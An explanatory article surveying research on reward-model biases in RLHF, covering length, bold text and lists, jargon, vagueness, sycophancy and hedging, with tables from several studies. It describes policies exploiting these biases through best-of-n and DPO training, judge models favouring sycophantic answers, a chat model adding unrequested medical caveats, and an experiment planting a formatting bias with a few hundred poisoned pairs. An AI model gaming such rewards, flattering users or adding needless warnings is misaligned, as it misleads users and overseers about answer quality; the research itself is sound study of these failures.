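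Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that corrections to its rankings depend on the setting. In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search, because style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes. In May 2026 it added corrections for battles that it starts in the middle of a user's chat with a single model. In those battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage.

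### When a longer answer is better

A preference for longer answers is sensible only when the extra words are useful. Suppose someone asks why they can't loosen the left pedal on their bicycle. A short answer recommends a longer wrench. A longer answer is more useful because it adds that left pedals have a reverse thread, so the person has been tightening theirs.

Suppose someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One model replies that it is 100 °C. Another gives the same figure but also restates the question, explains that boiling matters in cooking and science, and adds a summary. The second answer only looks more thorough. But if the user asks for a 500-word cover letter, a 120-word letter fails the task, even if it makes the same points as a longer one.

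Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, offer a rule for telling these cases apart. Under this rule, a preference for better content is acceptable at any length, while a preference for a longer answer with the same or worse content counts as length bias. This gives the right result for the pedal and the boiling point. It would give the wrong result for the cover letter, because it ignores the length the user asked for. It would also allow a preference for an answer with one extra useful sentence and five useless paragraphs.

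Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time. They had GPT-4o label whether each query asked for a list, explicitly or implicitly, but they don't report the rate separately for queries that did and didn't. Raters may have made some of those choices because the query called for a list.

An overall count cannot separate these cases either. Here are three invented groups of raters, each of which chooses the longer answer in 58% of pairs:

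| Raters | When the extra length adds wanted detail | When the extra length adds only words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward detail, ignore padding | 40% of pairs; longer answer wins 70% | 60% of pairs; longer answer wins 50% |
| Reward length itself | 40% of pairs; longer answer wins 58% | 60% of pairs; longer answer wins 58% |
| Reward detail, dislike padding | 60% of pairs; longer answer wins 74% | 40% of pairs; longer answer wins 34% |

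A reward model whose only input was length would learn the same weight from all three groups. A policy trained on that reward would then write longer answers for everyone, including the raters in the bottom row, who dislike padding. To find out which group real raters resemble, researchers need pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths.

### Altering one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to have more of one feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it. The team compared the two rewrites so that both answers would carry any side effects of rewriting.

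The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries each expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. The vagueness queries were mostly research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of answers, deciding each pair by majority. The team then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, and recorded which answer each model scored higher.

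| Feature enlarged | Reward models favoured the altered answer | People favoured the altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same as the models |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

Across the five features, the models favoured the altered answer more than 60% of the time on average, but less than half the time for jargon. The people picked the padded answer in about a third of pairs, close to the bottom row of the invented table, even though raters in natural data choose the longer answer slightly more than half the time.

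People's preference for lists, however, was about as strong as the reward models'. So if reward models lead chat systems to use too many bullet points, the raters' own taste is part of the cause, at least for single questions like those in the study.

The team also measured the correlation between the amount of each feature and the choices. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. If one answer has a feature and the other lacks it, and the answers are in random order, these correlations would mean that people chose the answer with the feature about 44% of the time and the model about 68% of the time.

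Some of this gap would appear even if the reward model had fitted its raters perfectly. A rater's choices vary, but a reward model always ranks the higher-scoring response first. If people choose lists 65.5% of the time, a perfectly fitted model scores lists 0.64 higher and ranks the list first in every pair where nothing else differs. Its rankings would correlate with lists more strongly than the raters' choices do, even though its weight on lists was exactly right. A larger correlation of the same sign is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance.

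A change of sign is much stronger evidence. If people choose the padded answer only a third of the time, a model that matched them would give padding a negative weight and almost never favour it, but the reward models favoured it 60% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the two correlations. Their signs are more telling, because on average the features correlated negatively with people's preferences and positively with the models'.

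### Whose choices the model should match

The comparison can't show that the models departed from the choices they learned from. Both correlations use the altered pairs, but the people who judged those pairs did not label the Skywork data. The judges were crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a test for AI-related tasks, except for vagueness, which three of the researchers judged themselves. A reward model could predict its own labellers' choices accurately and still fail to predict what these judges chose.

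This objection is strongest for jargon. The Skywork labels favour it, at 54.4%, whereas the crowd workers chose it only 20.9% of the time. The models may have learned this preference from their training labels.

The objection is weaker for length, vagueness and sycophancy. The team measured how strongly each feature correlated with the human labels in the 2,500 Skywork pairs, and for these three the correlation was about the same as on the altered pairs. A difference in taste between the two groups is therefore less likely to explain the models' preference for length. The check is imperfect because the Skywork answers also differ in content, so useful detail or other features could hide a preference for or against length.

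The human choices are also noisy. The 33.7% figure matches 30 of the 89 length pairs left after the team dropped ties and split votes, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 24% to 44%. Raters' agreement on these pairs was 71.9%, on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would score 75%, or about 71% if they picked "tie" as often as either answer. Raters leaned against padding overall, but their votes on individual pairs look close to random, so no model could reliably match the majority on each pair.

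The rewrites also did not isolate the features completely. In the team's example of a longer answer, the rewrite adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol to a plain sentence about exercise, so it adds content as well as length. It also adds phrases such as "muscular fortification", which people may have disliked more than the length. The paper prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the team did use that instruction, some of the "unstructured" answers could still have contained lists.

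Similar overall rates can hide disagreement on individual pairs. On sycophancy, the models chose the flattering answer nearly as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. If both sides had chosen independently and at random, they would have disagreed on about half. On structure, they disagreed on only 12.6%.

### Density rather than length

The results on altered pairs fit the idea that raters often prefer information density, or more useful content per word. Padding an answer always lowers its density, but adding content the user wants can maintain or raise it.

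The vagueness pairs test this more directly, because GPT-4o was told to keep the two versions at roughly the same length. One version made many general claims, and the other covered fewer points in depth. For a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions, the vague version listed headings such as data, technology and applications, with little under each. The specific version described how neural networks can learn the task from dialogues that contain ambiguity. The reward models favoured the vague version, while most of the judges chose the specific one. The judges agreed with one another more on vagueness (85.7%) than on any other feature, but they had also designed the study.

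Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, asked experts from an online retailer what makes a good summary of product reviews. The agreed list had seven properties, including conciseness and three that concern whether the summary faithfully covers the reviewers' points and opinions. The team trained a small reward model on only these seven scores, using 940 expert preferences, and then used it to train a summariser. Human judges preferred the summariser's output to that of the previous best systems 68% of the time.

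This shows that a reward built from coverage and conciseness can produce summaries that people like, without a separate term for length. It is less clear that raters use the same criteria for other tasks, since people expect summaries to be short. A language model computed the seven scores, and its coverage scores may rise with length.

Kim and colleagues, however, cite earlier studies in which human annotators often preferred longer answers even when the content was the same. Test conditions may explain some of the difference. The crowd workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than someone who labels hundreds of pairs a day. If so, hurried raters would be more likely to prefer padded answers, and two datasets could differ in length bias as much because of working conditions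 as because of the raters' taste.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a chat model which of two answers is better, because this is cheaper than asking a person. They can use its judgements as benchmark results or as labels for training a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge their altered pairs. All three models now have several successors, so the results may not hold for current judges.

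The judge models differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less for the reward models. The reward models had learned from preference data, while the judges were only given a general instruction to pick the better response. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair and was also a judge, so it may have favoured features of its own writing.

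Human judges are also an imperfect standard. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Raters can easily see that an answer is short, but they have to know or look up the facts to catch an error.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) compared the preferences of language-model judges with more concrete measures of alignment, using a large set of standardised tests, and found no correlation. A new training method can therefore raise a model's win rate with these judges without improving its results on those measures. Some benchmarks try to correct for length, one known cause of this mismatch. Zhao and colleagues, for example, evaluated their chat models with a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts GPT-4's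 verdicts for length.

When developers use these verdicts as training labels, the reward model learns the judge's preferences. The labels may favour padding more strongly than people do, so a reward model could fit them perfectly and still rely on length more than human raters do.

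## Length and formatting in trained reward models

Researchers can test a trained reward model directly by having it score answers. In an early test of this kind, described in *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH dialogues and had it score 4,000 answers from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The scores rose with the logarithm of the answer's length, and the researchers concluded that the reward model had learned a shortcut.

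The plot alone can't establish that, because it pools answers to what were presumably many different prompts, and a prompt that calls for a long answer may also draw high scores for other reasons. But Shen and colleagues explain well why such a shortcut would go unnoticed. Held-out pairs from the same dataset come from raters with the same leanings, so a model that follows length does as well on them as it did in training.

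Their fix also depends on length being easy to learn, which they did not measure separately. They trained a second, much smaller network alongside the reward model, with a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, and expected this network to learn little besides length.

### Memorised exceptions

By 2026 the question had become more specific. Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to know which human choices a reward model learns as instances of a general rule and which it has to store one by one. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares two probabilities for the same preference pair:

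memorisation = average P(rater's choice), pair in the training data − average P(rater's choice), pair held out

To estimate both, they trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from the other 5. They kept each person's pairs together so that a copy could not learn that person's tastes from their other pairs.

Suppose a rater prefers a one-line answer to a page-long one. If the 20 copies trained on the pair give the rater's choice an average probability of 0.90, and the 5 copies trained without it give an average of 0.30, the memorisation score is 0.60. A score of 0.05 is harder to interpret, because it could come from 0.95 and 0.90 or from 0.45 and 0.40. The team therefore analysed the two probabilities separately as well as their difference.

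They did this on two datasets. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, with the first answers in each conversation drawn from 21 models. The Community Alignment dataset supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and a single Llama model wrote all its answers. In both, the copies gave most pairs a high probability whether or not they had trained on them, and pairs with a large gap were rare.

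To find out what those rare pairs had in common, the team described every answer by 84 features, from word counts to politeness, and added what the datasets recorded about the people and models involved. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's probabilities from the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each group of features contributed.

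Length, word variety and sentence structure, treated as one group, had an average contribution in PRISM of 0.36 for held-out pairs and 0.15 for pairs seen in training. In the Community data the figures were 0.20 and 0.10. These features mattered about twice as much when a model had not seen the pair before. Memorisation was low when the rater had chosen the longer or more complex answer and high when the rater had chosen the shorter one, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the difference between the answers.

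A second analysis looked for features without a preset list. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features at a time, on the difference between the two answers' activations. GPT-5 then described each feature. In PRISM, pairs that the models got right only after training on them tended to have very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. The Community data showed no such clear split. Features about lists and prose appeared among pairs of every kind, perhaps because answers from the same model differ only subtly.

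### Why a cheap default would leave this pattern

Suppose the reward model learns early in training to favor length, as in the earlier worked example, until it scores the longer of two answers 0.8 higher. Each pair whose rater chose the shorter answer then affects the weight updates more than twice as strongly as each of the others, so training concentrates on these exceptions. The network can reduce its loss on them by finding a feature that explains them, such as the short answer being correct, or by memorizing them individually.

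If the network had found such a feature, it would also do well on exceptions it had never seen. Verhoeven and colleagues found that it did badly on those and well on the ones in its training data, which suggests it had memorized the latter. English past tenses work in a similar way. A learner who adds "-ed" to every new verb gets "walked" right without having heard it, but says "goed" until they memorize "went".

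The trouble with this argument is that a reward model with exactly the right weight on length would leave a similar trace. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 56% of the time and nothing else in the text predicts their choice. The best possible model would then give the longer answer a probability of 0.56 on unseen pairs. Here is how it would compare with a model that over-relies on length, if long training pushes every seen pair to 0.90 in both:

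| Reward model | Rater chose the longer answer: unseen, then memorisation | Rater chose the shorter answer: unseen, then memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight on length | 0.56, then 0.34 | 0.44, then 0.46 |
| Too much weight on length | 0.75, then 0.15 | 0.25, then 0.65 |

Both models memorise the exceptions more. They differ only in the size of the contrast, and the study has no baseline for how large it should be. Length counted for more on unseen pairs, but so would any useful feature, including a true quality concept that raters followed most of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models fall back on length for unfamiliar pairs, but weaker evidence that they do so more than the raters' choices justify.

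The set-up also made memorisation more likely. The team trained for three passes over the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for the Community data. An ordinary reward model would probably memorise fewer exceptions. The main experiment used a small network, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. A scaled-down rerun with three billion weights gave closely matching results, with slightly more memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues describe all of these results as associations and say a causal claim would require editing the networks' activations.

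In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each answer contributed most to memorisation, more than length did. The reward models had learned to favour certain models' writing, much as the human raters did, and had to memorise the cases in which the rater preferred an answer from a usually disliked model. They weren't told which model wrote each answer, so they must have recognised the writing. They also generalised easily to pairs in which the rater preferred an answer that complied with the request, but had to memorise those in which the rater preferred a refusal.

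The strength of the person's preference also strongly influenced memorisation, and the models memorised clear-cut pairs more than close ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good model would get the obvious cases right without having trained on them and use its memory for the hard ones. In PRISM, though, the training loss included the strength of each preference, which may have produced part of this effect.

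### Right answers, padded and unpadded

An experiment that holds correctness fixed can come closer to measuring over-reliance on length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a correct solution stays correct however many words surround it. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times longer with the same final answer, raising the average to 477 words.

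Five reward models scored all three solutions. The oldest was a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa language model. The other four were much newer. One of them, Skywork's Llama-based model, ranked first at the time of the study on RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test for reward models. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

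| Reward model | Correct solution, original length | Correct solution, padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The old model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length. It scored 83.7% when the correct solutions were padded because it favored longer solutions. It would presumably have preferred a padded incorrect solution to a short correct one just as readily, though the experiment did not include any such pairs.

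The newer models usually scored correct solutions above wrong ones, but did so less often when the correct solution was padded. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was at its original length and 44% of the time when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which the developers had curated, seemingly too aggressively, to remove a preference for long answers.

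A reward model that penalizes length still relies on it. Suppose a model gives 1.0 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, then deducts 0.4 for every extra 100 words. A correct solution that is padded to be 300 words longer than a wrong one gets 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and loses to it. If the deduction were a bonus, the correct solution would win, but 1.2 points of its 2.2-point lead would come from word count. In both cases, changing only the number of words can change which solution scores higher.

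Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, a feature can be spurious whether its effect is positive or negative. Curating the data changes how length correlates with the label, and can even reverse the correlation, but the network can still read an answer's length as easily as before. If length is the easiest feature to use, training on a new correlation in either direction encourages the model to rely on it.

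Some of the penalty is reasonable. Most readers would think a 170-word solution to a school problem worse at 477 words, and the crowd workers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues picked padded answers only about a third of the time. A reward model can therefore reasonably lower the score for padding, but it makes a mistake when it penalizes padding more than a wrong answer. The small Llama model may also have introduced errors while rewriting the solutions, since the researchers checked them for correctness before that step. Such errors would be a good reason for the padded versions to score lower.

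On broader material, the newer models still appear to score longer answers higher. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer ones. So a model can penalise a padded maths solution and still tend to give longer answers higher scores.

These correlations, however, pool answers to different prompts, as the 2023 plot presumably did. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models, and 0.08 on maths problems. Length may therefore decide which answer to a prompt scores higher less often than the pooled figures suggest. Part of the drop may occur because 64 samples from one chat model vary less in length than answers from many models.

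A single figure for a reward model's "length bias" can mislead because the direction and size of the effect depend on the model, the task and the kind of extra text. Fein and colleagues shrank the gaps on maths problems by removing a length direction from the activations.

They also found evidence that reward models respond to who wrote an answer. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the other nine, a rough gauge of how much the answer reads like that model's own writing. Over 4,800 answers, this measure's correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Correlations of this size predict little about the reward for any single answer, but they would be enough to bias a comparison between two chat models over thousands of prompts.

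### Bold text, lists, emojis and exclamation marks

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because it can often be removed without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from seven chat models, selected those that contained a given pattern, and made a second version of each with the pattern removed. They built 200 pairs for each pattern and used seven preference models to choose the better version. A model unaffected by the pattern would choose each version half the time.

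| Model | How it judges | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat model asked for a verdict | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to write verdicts | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise model on Llama 3 | Compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
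| OffsetBias | FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr | Reward implied by DPO | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% | 72% |

The percentages show how often each model chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half. The paper gives two different figures for Zephyr on lists. With 200 pairs, chance could move a result about seven points either way.

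Nearly every model favoured bold text. Models differed on emojis and exclamation marks, with some almost always preferring the version that had them and others the version without. FsfairX preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time. That is a strong aversion by the paper's own standard, in which 50% means no bias, yet the paper describes FsfairX as free of bias on emojis and exclamation marks. As with padded maths solutions, a reward model can rely on a surface feature by penalising it.

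A reward model picks the higher-scoring response however small the gap, so a figure like 98% shows how consistently bold text raises the score, but not by how much. To measure the size of the effect, researchers have to test whether formatting can outweigh a difference in content.

Zhang and colleagues give two cases of this, both with GPT-4 as the judge. In the first, two answers correctly calculated the shadow of a 60-metre building as about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with the more rigorous notation. After the researchers put key phrases of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one. In the second, bold text and a numbered list reversed its ranking of two answers to a question about the last word ever spoken. So formatting can outweigh a modest difference in quality, but these two cases don't show whether it can outweigh an error or how often such reversals happen.

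The frequency of a pattern in the training data also does not reliably predict whether a reward model will favor it. In FsfairX's training data, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of preferred answers and 15.9% of rejected ones. In Zephyr's, the figures were 22.5% and 24.0%. Yet FsfairX chose the version with exclamation marks 28.5% of the time, and Zephyr chose it 72% of the time. These counts fit only FsfairX's result, though Zhang and colleagues regard both results as consistent with the training data. Other features that accompany exclamation marks, or the networks that the two models started from, may explain the difference.

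### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to give a reward model a formatting bias. They started with a dataset scored by GPT-4, kept the pairs with clearly different scores, and deleted every example that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer used bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama 3 8B, and ran the same 200-pair test.

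| Share of planted pairs | Chose bold, after bold pairs | Chose lists, after list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. About 100 pairs were enough to raise the rate at which the model chose the list from about half the time to more than 70%.

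This is roughly what the theory of easily learned features predicts. Llama 3 8B had already been trained for chat and wrote many lists, so its activations must contain information about them. The reward head needs to put only a modest weight on that information, and each planted pair gives a clean signal because its two answers differ in nothing else.

The design also made it unusually easy to plant a bias, because removing every other formatted answer left none of the counterexamples that steered models away from spurious features in the experiments by Lovering and colleagues. In ordinary preference data, lists appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so 500 biased pairs among 70,000 would have less effect. The result is most relevant to formats that are rare in the data, such as bold text, where the model may see only a small, lopsided sample.

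With no planted pairs, the reward model still chose bold text 57.5% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that deleting formatted examples does not fully remove the bias. That result may be chance, since in a second run of the deletion approach the model chose bold text 49% of the time and lists 52.5%. A model trained on the data with its formatting left in chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%, so ordinary data produced a bias as strong as the planted one.

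### How selection and training use the bias

Best-of-n selection is enough to exploit a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B with 805 prompts. When the reward model's training data included planted pairs favoring bold text and lists, the share of winning answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no planted pairs.

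Training has a larger effect. The team started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold text. They trained it with the doubly biased reward model, using offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the policy wrote all its answers before training, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Iterative DPO split the same 60,000 prompts into three rounds, and the policy wrote new answers at the start of each.

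| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO used bold text six times as often as offline DPO, although both methods had the same number of reward scores to learn from. A rough calculation shows why generating new answers matters. Suppose the policy writes five independent answers per prompt. If 0.4% of its answers contain bold text, only about 2% of prompts will have an answer with bold text for the reward model to select. If 4% do, about 18% of prompts will. Offline DPO uses only the first set of answers, while each new round of iterative DPO gives the reward model more answers with bold text to select.

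Heavy use of bold text also appeared without planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared their policies with one from earlier work, trained by iterative DPO from the same starting model on a reward with no planted bias. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any other in the table. Its reward model was trained on a larger set of preference data, in which any preference for bold text came from the raters and GPT-4.

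The policies that used more bold text also have higher win rates in the last column of the table, but these win rates can't distinguish better answers from answers with more bold text. They come from AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge and adjusts for length but not for formatting. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time. On GSM8K, where a program can check the result, accuracy was 76.9% for the starting model, 80.5% after iterative DPO and 73.6% after PPO.

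## Hedging, vagueness and confident tone

Researchers can strip the bold text from an answer and leave its claims as they were. Tone is harder to separate from content, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" is itself a claim about how likely the answer is to be right. The word "hedging" also covers three different habits. Here is each of them in reply to someone who asks how long to soft-boil an egg:

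| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Six minutes in boiling water. |
| Expressed uncertainty | I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's six minutes in boiling water. |
| Vagueness | The ideal time depends on several factors, and getting it right makes a real difference to the texture. |
| Stock caveat | Six minutes in boiling water. Please consult a medical professional before eating undercooked eggs. |

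A writer who expresses uncertainty still makes a specific claim, and if they use such phrases mainly when they are at risk of being wrong, the phrases help the reader decide how much to trust it. The vague answer sounds confident but makes no claim that could turn out false. The stock caveat would be the same however much the writer knew about eggs.

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they favoured vague answers. The team suggests that vagueness may go unpenalised in the training data because vague statements are harder to prove wrong. If so, a policy that is unsure of a fact can earn more reward by being vague than by admitting its uncertainty.

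Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) give examples of stock caveats in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* but don't measure how they affect reward. They asked Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been trained with RLHF, how to make sloe gin. It warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. When the researchers told it to answer assertively, it began a recipe in a cheerful tone but still advised consulting a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. This shows that a confident answer can contain a caveat. The habit may not come from the reward, because the researchers' standard prompt for the model also asked for safe answers. Scoring the same answer with and without the caveat, as Zhang and colleagues did with emojis, would show how the caveat affects a reward model's score.

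### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. They had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to answers, and used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

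| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in them. Even if every flag was correct, they caught fewer than one in ten of the faulty assertive answers, compared with just over half of the faulty cautious ones.

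The researchers' own figures rest on small samples. They are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. Chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, though. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which the team left out of these figures, and tended to make answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

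Crowdworkers agreed with one another least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). When a separate group rated overall quality, refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive. If raters who label preference pairs behave the same way, they often choose answers that contain confidently stated errors.

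### Raters and doubt

Raters could also penalise doubt directly. To check for this, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) counted "weakeners", which express doubt, and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", in the preference data used to train OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model.

Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Raters chose about 47% of the answers with a weakener and 48% of those with a strengthener, so they did not favour emphatic certainty either. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a human bias against uncertainty, but the counts can't establish that, because hedged answers may also have been worse. When the same team had GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023 answer exam questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%. A rater who judged only accuracy would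 therefore still reject hedged answers more often.

The reward model's preference was far stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners means a 99.7% chance that the rater prefers the plain one. The 47% in the data corresponds to a gap of only about 0.12. But the openings stopped before giving any answer, so they looked little like the model's training text, and the gap may not be the same size for whole answers.

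Penalising expressions of doubt is enough to make a chat model sound overconfident, even if the reward model doesn't favour emphasis. When Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an assistant's answer or look it up, nearly 90% relied on it when it included a phrase expressing certainty, about as many when it was a plain statement, and only about 10% when it included a phrase expressing doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives sample ratings from five people that are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 100, a sentence with "I'm positive" averaged 90, a plain statement 78, and a sentence with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" 55.

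*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the earlier finding about readers to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which also found that language models favour decisiveness and hedge little. Neither paper repeats the experiment on whether assertive wording hides factual errors from raters, so the evidence for that effect still comes from crowdworkers judging models from 2023.

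### How reward models score a hedged answer

Fein and colleagues started from a ranking that a good reward model should follow on questions it can answer:

r(correct, plain) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, plain)

Needless doubt makes a correct answer a little less useful, but doubt warns the reader when the answer is wrong. The team took questions from four benchmarks and introduced each answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table averages each model's results over the four benchmarks.

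| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat plain wrong answer | Accuracy points lost by hedging the correct answer | Plain beat hedged correct answer, on questions the model got right | Plain beat hedged correct answer, on questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 34% | 9.4 | 70% | 54% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 5% | 27.1 | 98% | 94% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 5% | 30.6 | 99% | 91% |
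| Skywork (Qwen3, 8B) | 13% | 23.1 | 97% | 92% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 26% | 22.6 | 95% | 74% |

All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. The only exception on a single benchmark was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions with believable wrong answers, where the hedged version won 63% of the time. Against a plain wrong answer, the correct answer won about 66% of the time when plain and about 44% when hedged, an average drop of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped least, but it was already at chance.

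The last two columns test whether the preference for plain wording depends on how well the reward model can judge the answer. On questions it gets wrong, it judges the answer poorly, so a hedge should lower the score less. For the Skywork models, a hedge lowered the score almost as much as before.

Fein and colleagues then estimated the direction in the activations that separates hedged from plain answers by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. They removed that direction before the reward head, and the 22.6-point loss almost disappeared. The models now preferred the plain correct answer 59% to 72% of the time on questions they got right, but only 33% to 48% of the time on questions they got wrong. A large fixed penalty for hedging seems to have hidden a weaker preference that followed correctness.

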